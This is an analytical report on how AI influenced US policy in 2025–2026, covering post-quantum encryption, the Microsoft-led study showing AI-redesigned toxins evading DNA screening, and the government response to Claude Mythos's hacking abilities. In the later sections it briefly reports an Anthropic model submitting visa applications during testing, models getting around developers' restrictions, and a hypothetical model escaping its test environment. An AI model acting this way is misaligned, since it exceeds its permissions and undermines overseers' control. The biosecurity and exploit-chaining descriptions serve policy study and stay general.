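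The clearest sign in the encryption case that AI changed government policy is the three agencies' statement that the administration had "further accelerated" the switch as AI advanced. The June order had not mentioned AI. Officials could be using AI to justify something they already wanted, and NIST has not yet published the new dates. But the officials are acting on specific discoveries, and Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other technology companies endorsed the faster switch the same day (Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). AI seems to have sped up the policy without changing its direction.

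The secrecy also removes the main advantage of a mathematical finding, which is that anyone can check it. Anthropic could publish the HAWK attack because nobody depended on HAWK. Publishing a flaw in a method that protects bank accounts could help criminals before the banks replaced the method. The public therefore has to trust the NSA, and many cryptographers don't. In 2007 researchers showed that a random-number generator in a NIST standard could contain a back door. NIST didn't advise people to stop using the generator until 2013, after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had put one there.

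### Why deployed standards fall slowly

HAWK left NIST's contest within a day because its removal affected almost no one outside the team that designed it. NIST had other candidates, and the contest was meant to eliminate weak ones. A candidate has to show that it deserves to be selected, so even an attack that nobody could carry out in practice may be enough to rule it out.

SHA-1, a 1995 NIST standard that computers use to detect changes in a file, took a very different course. Researchers published a theoretical attack in 2005, and others produced a working one in 2017. NIST restricted SHA-1 in stages and set the end of 2030 as the deadline for removing it, 25 years after the theoretical attack.

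Much of the delay comes from finding and replacing the old algorithms. Organisations often do not know where they use a particular algorithm, because it is built into identity cards, network equipment and software from many suppliers. NIST (2025) calls the ability to swap algorithms without interrupting operations "crypto agility", and the current switch has shown that many systems lack it. If a bank replaces its algorithm before its partners do, its computers may no longer be able to connect to theirs.

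Federal agencies also need products that have passed NIST's validation tests. NIST officials told CyberScoop that staff losses have lengthened the queue for testing. The June order directed the Commerce Department to speed up the tests. AI could help with some of the work of switching, for example by searching old code for RSA, but someone still has to test the replacement in a live payment system or power station. Soghoian warns that a rushed switch could take important systems down.

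AI may lengthen the time between learning that a standard is weak and being able to stop using it. Even if a model had found the first attack on SHA-1 in 60 hours, organisations would have needed years to remove the algorithm.

### The NSA and AI research on encryption

The discoveries may also lead to restrictions on the research that produced them. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). The sources said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. The NSA responded on December 8 that it was not slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026).

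If the Reuters report is right, the fastest policy change in this case was a voluntary pause that the NSA requested and the companies accepted, and no other body could veto it. Reuters could not establish whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Binding rules would face more obstacles. In the 1990s the government tried to control the export of encryption software and largely failed. A federal appeals panel held in 1999 that the controls on source code violated the First Amendment, although the court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case. A voluntary pause is much harder to challenge, because companies that have agreed to it are unlikely to sue.

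Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has defended the government's right to decide how this research proceeds and who sees the results. If a model found a flaw in a widely used method, great harm could follow if the flaw became public before a replacement was ready. OpenAI and Anthropic have also restricted customers' ability to look for such flaws. Soghoian objects that foreign companies will do the same research anyway, since "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Cryptographers outside the government would meanwhile lose the chance to find and repair weaknesses first.

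The strength of his objection depends on how far ahead the American companies are. One of the Reuters sources said the pause had delayed Anthropic by nearly two months, and cited estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind. If those estimates hold for cryptography, the pause has already used up more than half of the lead.

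## AI protein design, DNA synthesis screening and the Biological Weapons Convention

Someone would have to make an AI-designed toxin to confirm that it works, whereas anyone can confirm an attack on an encryption scheme by running it. In late 2023, researchers at Microsoft began to test whether AI could redesign toxic proteins so that the software that screens DNA orders would miss them. It could, and the software's makers produced an update after about ten months of work. The US government did not replace its rules on who must use such software until November 2026, and the Biological Weapons Convention has not changed.

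### What DNA suppliers sell and what they check

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company such as Twist Bioscience, which makes the DNA and ships it. Some laboratories instead make DNA themselves with a machine called a benchtop synthesiser. Cells use DNA as instructions for making proteins, and a few proteins are toxins or help viruses infect people.

AI design tools produce only a sequence, which someone still has to turn into physical DNA. Orders for synthetic DNA are therefore a good place to check for misuse. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* points out that an order shows both what someone wants and who they are. Suppliers that screen therefore use software to compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and they check that the customer is genuine. They may still fill an order that produces a match, because a vaccine laboratory, for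 example, may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus.

Screening began as self-regulation in 2009, when leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. The US government issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and revised it in 2023. Since then it has tried to make screening a condition of federal research money (*The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, 2026). No American law requires every supplier to screen every order. Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. According to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, the European Commission has included screening in a proposed biotechnology law. The law would bind suppliers if the Parliament and the Council adopt it.

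### The Microsoft-led study

Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann led the study, published in *Science* in October 2025. Their team used AI tools to generate roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Each variant had an altered sequence but was meant to keep the original's structure, and possibly its effect. The team then ran the corresponding DNA through four screening tools.

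The screening tools flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants, and their performance varied widely. One tool missed more than 75 percent of the potential toxins, and up to 100 percent of the variants of one toxin escaped detection (Ticong, 2025, *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens, Microsoft-Led Team Finds*).

The researchers kept the problem quiet while they worked on it, and alerted the suppliers' consortium and federal biosecurity experts before publishing, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2024) reports that after the update, the tools caught an average of 97 percent of the variants that computer predictions rated as more likely to work. The figure leaves out variants that probably do nothing,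 which is reasonable because missing a harmless protein does no damage. But because it is an average across several tools, a supplier using a weaker one gets less protection.

A larger limitation is that the study was done entirely on computers. Nobody knows how many of the variants would be toxic, and finding out would have meant producing potential toxins. A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as stand-ins. Its results suggest that the design tools it tested may not be good enough to make proteins that get past the updated software and still work.

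In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (July 2026), Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues tested the updated software on short pieces of the redesigned genes, which was a harder task. Two of the four tools managed this without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. The researchers still expect this kind of screening to become less effective, because it looks for resemblance to known threats and future AI tools may design working proteins that resemble nothing known. Software that predicts what a protein does would be a better defence, but nobody has a version ready for use.

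Outsiders cannot check all of this as freely as they could check the attack on HAWK. The team withheld the supplementary data because it could help an attacker, and researchers must apply for access. The software's makers were among the authors, so they did not have to rely on anyone else's account of the findings, but legislators and the public mostly have to.

### American policy from 2024 to 2026

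The first federal screening requirement came from President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which gave the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) 180 days to write a framework. The deadline fell on a Saturday, and OSTP published the framework that Monday, April 29, 2024. The announcement, OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), presented it as a way to manage the risks of AI in biology. Fear of what AI could do had therefore influenced the policy before anyone had published a test of the software.

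Agencies were due to apply the framework to their grants from late April 2025. Suppliers would largely vouch for their own compliance. From October 2026, suppliers were to screen shorter sequences and look for a wider range of threats, according to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. On May 5, 2025 he signed Executive Order 14292, which dealt mainly with risky research on pathogens but also gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the screening framework. The two administrations wanted much the same kind of screening. OSTP's 2024 announcement had called for it to be "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable", and Trump's order used the same words in a passage quoted by EBRC (2025), a consortium of engineering biologists. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further. It said that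 every institution with federal research funding should have to use suppliers that screen, and that the government should enforce this without relying on suppliers' own assurances, but it set no date for either.

OSTP missed the August deadline. More than a year later, the health department was still promising an update "once the new framework is available" on its web page, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Trump's order also set a 180-day deadline for proposals to Congress on research without federal funding, according to ARI (2025). In June 2026 the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking OSTP by letter what extra authority it needed from Congress, so OSTP had probably not answered publicly by then.

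| Step | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First screening framework | April 27, 2024 | Published April 29, 2024 |
| Revised or replacement framework | August 3, 2025 | Published November 5, 2026, 15 months late |
| New policy on high-risk pathogen research | September 2, 2025 | Published July 2026, about 10 months late |
| Proposals to Congress on privately funded research | November 1, 2025 | No public sign of them by June 2026 |
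| Wider screening under the 2024 framework | October 2026 | Overtaken by the replacement |
| Replacement policy fully in force | October 2027 | Pending |

The study in Science probably did not cause the replacement, because Trump ordered the change five months before the study appeared. Federal experts already knew about the weakness before his order, so their knowledge of it may have influenced the replacement's content.

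### What the November policy requires

Under the new policy, anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesis machines from approved suppliers. NIST will test the screening software. The health department will keep the public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, and keep the records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must run only jobs that verified software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

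The penalties are severe for a funding rule. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a violation can cost a researcher's whole institution its federal funding, with a ban of up to five years. But a company that takes no federal money can still buy DNA from any supplier, and a supplier with only such customers has little reason to pay for screening. The next president can also revise the policy without Congress.

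Biosecurity experts gave the new US policy on synthetic DNA a qualified welcome in interviews with Science magazine, reported in Chinese by 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories, and that pathogens can be altered without ordering synthetic DNA. Endy also doubted that NIST would get the money for its new work. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding", so a budget cut could stall the policy even if it is not repealed.

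Only Congress can clearly extend the screening duty to everyone. The government might try to interpret existing laws on dangerous pathogens as covering all DNA orders, and ARI has asked Congress to make that authority clearer. Unless Congress does so, a supplier could sue, and under Loper Bright a judge would not have to defer to the government's interpretation. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would cover private customers too, but neither had become law by early December 2026. Both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, and NTI is aiming for a combined bill early in the next one.

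### Comparing the companies with the government

Microsoft's project and the federal effort both began in the autumn of 2023. Microsoft's team spent ten months on the problem, and the company's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* reports that the update went to DNA suppliers around the world. The federal requirement will take full effect in October 2027, four years after Biden's order.

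Comparing the software makers with OSTP is a little unfair to the government. A handful of companies agreed to improve products they already sold, and they needed only their own managers' consent. OSTP had to decide who must screen, how to verify that they do, and what happens to those who refuse. The software update also did nothing about suppliers that don't screen at all, and only a government can compel them to.

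The government wrote the 2024 framework in six months, less time than the software update took. Most of the delay came from withdrawing that framework and taking 18 months to write another. If the first had stayed in place, suppliers would have faced the tighter rules on shorter sequences in October 2026 instead of October 2027. The second framework adds independent testing and real penalties. Whether these justify the extra year depends mostly on whether NIST gets enough money to do the testing.

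### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits its members from developing, producing, acquiring or keeping biological weapons. Article IV requires each member to take "any necessary measures" to prevent such activity on its territory. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* suggests that the article may already oblige members to require DNA screening, now that free screening software exists. This reading is reasonable, but each government decides what is necessary, and no international body can overrule it.

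The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate to check whether members comply. The negotiators left out inspections, partly because the Soviet Union would not accept them and partly because Western governments doubted that biological weapons had much military value. The Soviet Union then built an enormous secret biological weapons programme. Inspections would also be difficult, because a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use the same fermenters and microbes, and staff can destroy a small stock before an inspector arrives.

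From 1995 to 2001 the Convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant sites and accept visits. The United States rejected it in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose biodefence and commercial secrets, and the talks collapsed. A member that suspects another of violating the Convention can still complain to the UN Security Council, but any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation. When Russia brought a complaint in 2022 with accusations about laboratories in Ukraine, only China voted with it.

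### President Trump's proposal for AI verification

On September 23, 2025, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not say what data the system would use, who would run it or what would happen after it flagged a possible violation. The convention still has no verification regime, and it is unclear whether the administration has since given other members a detailed plan.

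An AI system could plausibly help monitor compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention by reading every published paper on a pathogen, comparing a country's declarations with its imports of equipment, or searching satellite images for new high-containment laboratories. But a government that hides a weapons programme will keep it out of journals and trade statistics.

False alarms would be a problem even with good data. Suppose the system monitors 10,000 laboratories, of which ten are doing prohibited work. If it catches 90 percent of those ten and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, it will flag nine violators and about 500 legitimate laboratories. Fewer than two in 100 alarms would be genuine. Someone would then have to visit the flagged sites, but the convention has no inspectors and only a few permanent support staff. The system would therefore revive the dispute that ended the talks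 in 2001, over whether the United States and others will let foreign inspectors into their laboratories.

Trust would also be hard to achieve. Russia and China would hardly accept an accusation based on an American model whose workings they could not examine, and the United States would be just as reluctant to accept one based on a Chinese model. The members could build a model jointly and publish its methods, but publication would also show a violator what to avoid.

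### What consensus does to change

Treaties are harder to change than other legal instruments, and the Biological Weapons Convention is especially hard because its members make decisions at their conferences by consensus. Any of the nearly 190 member governments can block a proposal, including one with something to hide. In 2022 the members set up a working group on strengthening the convention, including its verification. The group met repeatedly but ended its December 2024 session without agreement.

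The convention also allows a majority of members to bring an amendment into force, but the amendment binds only the governments that accept it. A country with a secret programme would not accept it. The best argument for consensus is that a verification system without Russia, China or the United States would miss some of the countries that the others most want to check.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules on market access could spread screening abroad without a multilateral agreement. A German or Chinese supplier that wants orders from American university laboratories may have to meet the American standard, and may find it simpler to screen every customer. This would make it harder for a lone criminal or a small group to obtain dangerous DNA, but it would not stop a state that makes its own, which is the problem the Biological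 Weapons Convention is meant to address.

### Disputed danger, or too little priority

Some of the slowness may reflect doubt about the threat. James Diggans, who runs biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, says "close to zero" people have tried to order malicious proteins. According to *ADAPT*, the US National Academy of Sciences concluded in April 2025 that existing AI tools could not design a virus from scratch. But by September, researchers had published the first working genomes generated entirely by AI, for viruses that infect bacteria. These genomes closely resemble natural ones, so screening can detect them. Gronvall thinks screening is necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against any outbreak, natural or deliberate.

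Such doubts bear on how much to spend on screening, but they do not explain why OSTP took 549 days over a task with a 90-day deadline. The administration had decided by May 2025 that it wanted screening, and it repeated this in July. There was little organised opposition. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined American DNA manufacturers in an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Suppliers that already screen have a commercial reason to want a mandate, because they compete with firms that save money by not screening.

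Low priority and thin staffing fit the American record better. IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full-time on DNA synthesis security. Officials also had to divide their attention between the framework and the larger dispute over risky pathogen research, which was the main subject of Trump's order and which OSTP settled first. In Congress, a measure with almost no opposition can still fail because no leader gives it floor time. Doubt about the danger probably contributes, since legislators can postpone action on a threat that has not yet hurt anyone.

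The Soviet biological weapons programme proved that a member of the Biological Weapons Convention would cheat on a large scale, and governments then spent six years negotiating a remedy. The talks failed because the United States thought inspections would expose more of its own secrets than they would reveal about other countries. Better evidence that AI can design dangerous proteins would do little to change that judgment, and might make governments more protective of their own laboratories.

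## Claude Mythos and the change in US policy on frontier AI

The White House took 18 months to replace its framework for screening DNA orders, but it acted much faster on frontier AI. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that later found the attack on HAWK. By June 2 President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the government before releasing them, and ten days later the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two newer Anthropic models. Mythos did not draft or argue for these measures, so if it changed policy, it did so because officials feared what people could do with it.

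### The policy before Mythos

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence. The order required companies training the largest models to share some of their safety test results with the government, according to Goldman (2026), *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*. The companies ran the tests themselves. The Biden administration also created the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate the models.

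Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced AI (Klare, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, 2026). In February Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June. The AI Action Plan of July 2025 described a race with China and called for removing regulatory barriers, and in December Trump signed an order to curb states' power to regulate AI.

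The government never stopped testing models altogether. By early May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of unreleased models, and the centre's tasks under the Action Plan included assessing frontier models for national security risks. The administration mainly objected to forcing companies to take part and to the idea that AI safety was an urgent problem.

### What Anthropic announced in April

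A "zero-day" is a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Anthropic said Mythos Preview could find zero-days in every major operating system and web browser and exploit them if a user asked it to. The model could also combine several flaws into one attack. For example, one flaw might let an attacker run code in a browser tab, a second might let that code escape the browser, and a third might give it control of the computer.

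Anthropic did not release the model to the public but gave selected companies and agencies access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their systems first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called an urgent meeting with financial executives about what the model might mean for their industry, according to *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. OpenAI soon gave selected users GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities.

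When Anthropic planned to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120, the White House opposed the plan on security grounds. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that officials also objected because they worried the company lacked the computing power to serve government users too, which Anthropic denied. The article's author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

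The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which in February had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then declared the company a "supply chain risk", which largely barred it from federal contracts. By May some officials were phasing Anthropic's models out of government while others were trying to get Mythos into more agencies. The NSA was using Mythos to search for flaws in Microsoft's products.

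### From talk of licensing to a voluntary order

On May 5 the Commerce Department announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed similar agreements in 2024. The next day Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that future models might have to be "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". A company can't sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, so Hassett was describing a licensing requirement. Other officials wanted the government to see new models before release without having the power to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*.

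The White House invited AI executives to watch Trump sign an order on May 21. He called off the signing hours beforehand, reportedly after the White House's recently departed AI adviser, David Sacks, raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). CSIS also mentions opposition from technology executives.

Trump signed the order privately on June 2. Its text is nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on May 22 (Pompilio, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*). The notable change was that the government's early-access period fell from 90 days to 30. The scheme in the leaked draft was already voluntary, so the administration had dropped Hassett's idea of a licence before Trump cancelled the signing.

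OpenAI had matched Mythos within about a month, so a developer that held back a model for 90 days could lose its lead to a rival that did not take part. The shorter period reduces that risk, but it also leaves government testers a third of the time to find out what a model can do.

The order, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is Executive Order 14409. It gave officials 60 days to set up the following process:

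1. The NSA and other agencies develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computers. The NSA's director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners.
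4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that hospitals or banks, for example, can repair their systems early.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, not before public release as several accounts say, so the government may have the model for longer before the public does. The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was excellent at designing biological viruses but poor at hacking would not meet it.

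A developer that declines to take part faces no penalty. The order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance. It also directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

In September the framework was still confidential. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), twenty-eight groups, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the liberal Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of it. But they argued that sharing it only with the largest companies disadvantaged smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed to see it before writing a law.

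### Eighteen days of export control

On June 12 the Commerce Department barred anyone who was not a US national from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic says Fable 5 has stronger safeguards than Mythos 5. American export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even inside the United States. The directive therefore covered foreign engineers at American companies as well as security specialists in allied countries. Anthropic suspended both models for everyone the next day, probably because it had no quick way to check users' nationality.

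The European Union had obtained access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation and lost it within days. On June 26, Anthropic announced it could provide Mythos 5 to a select group of American companies and agencies. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the directive by letter on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to the public worldwide on July 1, according to *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) by the British think tank Chatham House.

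For those 18 days, Anthropic needed the government's permission to serve its customers, although Trump's order had disclaimed mandatory clearance less than two weeks earlier. The disclaimer only limited what officials could do under one section of the order, so the Commerce Department kept its separate power over exports.

OpenAI had a similar experience without a formal directive. In late June it released its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners first, reportedly because the government asked it to.

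### The companies' accord

On September 29 the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed a one-page accord with Trump at the White House. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. The Chinese financial journalist 鲍 describes four layers of safeguards in *AI沙皇”人选定了！白宫成立“超级智能”工作组*, including internal controls, outside audits and oversight by company boards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", which means the companies face no legal penalty for breaking it.

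The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met administration officials and agreed to the dates in the table. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are still voluntary.

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
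| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls are supposed to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company could keep its promise by signing a contract on December 31.

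The companies also choose and pay the auditors. Gary McGraw, who runs a nonprofit group on AI security, had warned Goldman in May about a related problem with government testing. His group has identified 23 security risks inside the models, where only the developers can manage them. An auditor who can only send prompts to a model and read its answers may miss these risks.

Scott Kupor, who directs the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources agency, thinks audits and reports to company boards could work as well as conventional regulation because they have consequences under securities law. If an auditor told a company's board that its model kept escaping from its test environment, but the company assured investors that its controls worked, investors could sue for fraud. That threat gives directors a reason to take the audit seriously. But securities law protects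 investors, so it may not help others harmed by a badly controlled model, such as a hospital that loses its records.

### The task force

On October 4, Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its three vice chairs are Kupor; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Sacks is an outside adviser.

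The task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. One of its aims is to prevent "overregulation", according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

The task force took its first action before it had formally met. A State Department spokesman said that an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). In response, the task force's leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about hacks, breaches and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).

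The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started the 120-day period for its report (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report is therefore due around February 12, 2027. The task force also commissioned a study from the president's council of science advisers, which Sacks joined when he left the White House. The study will cover cybersecurity and infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of AI models. Members did not discuss new laws or rules at the October meeting (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

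In early December the task force had about two months left. By then the White House had gained more influence over the Commerce Department's testing centre, whose name now also includes "Super Intelligence". In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026)). Political staff could press the centre to clear a favoured company's model or find problems with a rival's.

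### What caused the change

The June 2 order's contents are good evidence that Mythos's abilities mattered. The threshold for a covered model depends entirely on hacking ability, and the clearinghouse exists to find and fix software flaws. Bessent, whose department leads the clearinghouse, had met the bankers about Mythos in April. Biden's order had also dealt with biological risks, so if Trump's officials had simply adopted Biden's view, they would probably have covered biology too. Hassett also named Mythos as "the first" of the models that the government needed a system for.

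Mythos itself may have mattered less than the general advance in AI. OpenAI had a comparable model within about a month, so officials would probably have faced the same problem by May or June even if Anthropic had never built Mythos.

Anthropic's decisions about the release also affected the government's response. Anthropic described the danger publicly, withheld the model from general release and chose who could use it, so officials immediately had to decide whether those were the right people. If Anthropic had kept Mythos to itself, officials might have known much less about it. The "trusted partners" in Trump's order closely resemble Glasswing's partners. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound powerful, but the NSA could test its claims and chose to use the model.

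Lobbying better explains why the order was weak than why it was issued. Chatham House reports that the early-access period fell from 90 days to 30 after lobbying. CSIS thinks the change was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and others who shared the industry's concerns. But a voluntary system suited the leading developers, and sources there told Axios that the companies were cooperating with the White House, partly to avoid stricter measures.

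Sacks's departure may not explain the change, even though he had dismissed warnings about AI as the work of a "doomer industrial complex". If he did stop the May signing, he still had considerable influence after he left. The testing centre also changed leadership in late April, when Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher whom the administration had dismissed after a few days. Fall took over about a week before Commerce announced its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, so the negotiations had probably begun before he arrived.

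Klare includes the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic among the reasons for the new approach. The dispute was probably one reason for a national security memorandum in early June that allowed agencies to drop AI suppliers whose conduct conflicts with government policy. It might also explain why the Commerce Department issued a directive against Anthropic while OpenAI reportedly received only a request. But a dispute with one company would not lead the government to ask all of them for early access.

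The visa applications and the secret discoveries about encryption came too late to have caused the June order. The visa incident prompted the task force's warning to AI companies in the autumn, and officials discussed the encryption discoveries with the companies on December 3. Klare also mentions evidence that advanced models had got around their developers' restrictions, which he thinks contributed to the administration's earlier change of mind.

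Some officials may have wanted more testing of AI models before Mythos appeared, which complicates the case that Mythos caused the change in policy. In early May the White House cyber office was working on a plan for the Pentagon to test AI models before federal, state and local governments used them. An anonymous source told Axios that this work had begun before Mythos appeared (Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*). However, the plan concerned models that governments use, whereas the June order covers models that companies intend to release to anyone.

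Government testing would therefore probably have expanded without Mythos, but more slowly. Alarm about Mythos and similar models best explains why Trump signed an order in June and why the order focused on hacking. The order required little, probably more because of the companies and their allies in the administration than because of the model.

### A sharp reversal or a light touch

Axios called the administration's new interest in vetting models a "sea change". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told Goldman it was "a 180" for an administration that had opposed any regulation and tried to stop the states from adopting their own. On this reading, AI became so dangerous that even committed deregulators had to make an exception.

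CSIS disagrees, arguing that "accelerationists", people who want AI to develop as fast as possible, were still in charge and that the order was unlikely to change what companies did. The major developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department, and the order mostly extended them to more agencies. CSIS also criticises putting the Treasury in charge of the clearinghouse, because most of the government's cyber expertise is elsewhere.

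Trump's order is weaker than Biden's because it only invites companies to report instead of requiring them to. But it is potentially stronger in another respect, since officials can now examine the models directly, whereas Biden's order covered the results of the companies' own tests. The NSA might, for example, test whether a model can attack the control software of a particular power plant, which the company might not think to do.

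The CSIS assessment covers only the June 2 order. The export-control directive ten days later is harder to describe as a light touch, since it took two products away from every user. Chatham House concluded in July that the government was regulating powerful AI "in a way that it previously indicated it wouldn't". *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had reviewed top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google by October. Developers that saw Anthropic lose its customers overnight have a strong reason to volunteer their models for review.

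The administration was still divided. Curi reports that Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had encouraged some oversight, while Sacks and Michael were wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Michael is now responsible for the system through which AI companies report incidents.

CSIS has been mostly right about legal obligations, since in early December federal law still did not generally require developers to show the government new models before release. The reversal is clearer in what officials are willing to demand. In 2025 they mocked the idea of reviewing models before release, and a year later they asked for early access, restricted who could use certain models and told companies to report incidents promptly.

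### Executive action was quick and easy to reverse

The measures of 2026 needed very few people's agreement.

| Measure | Date | Whose agreement it needed | Binding on companies? | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New testing agreements | May 5 | Commerce and each company | No general duty | Reviews of top models by October |
| Executive Order 14409 | June 2 | The president | No | Framework still confidential in September |
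| Export-control directive | June 12 | Commerce | Yes | Lifted June 30 |
| Accord | September 29 | The president and six companies | No | Deadlines set on December 3 |
| Task force | October 4 | The president | No | Report due around February 12, 2027 |

None of these measures went through notice and comment. The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) does not cover the president, and agencies can accept a voluntary offer without rulemaking. Export controls can also bind companies without rulemaking. Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, Commerce's usual authority in this field, from the APA's main requirements for rulemaking and judicial review. If Commerce used that power against Anthropic, the company could not have brought an ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious challenge and would have had to rely mostly on constitutional arguments.

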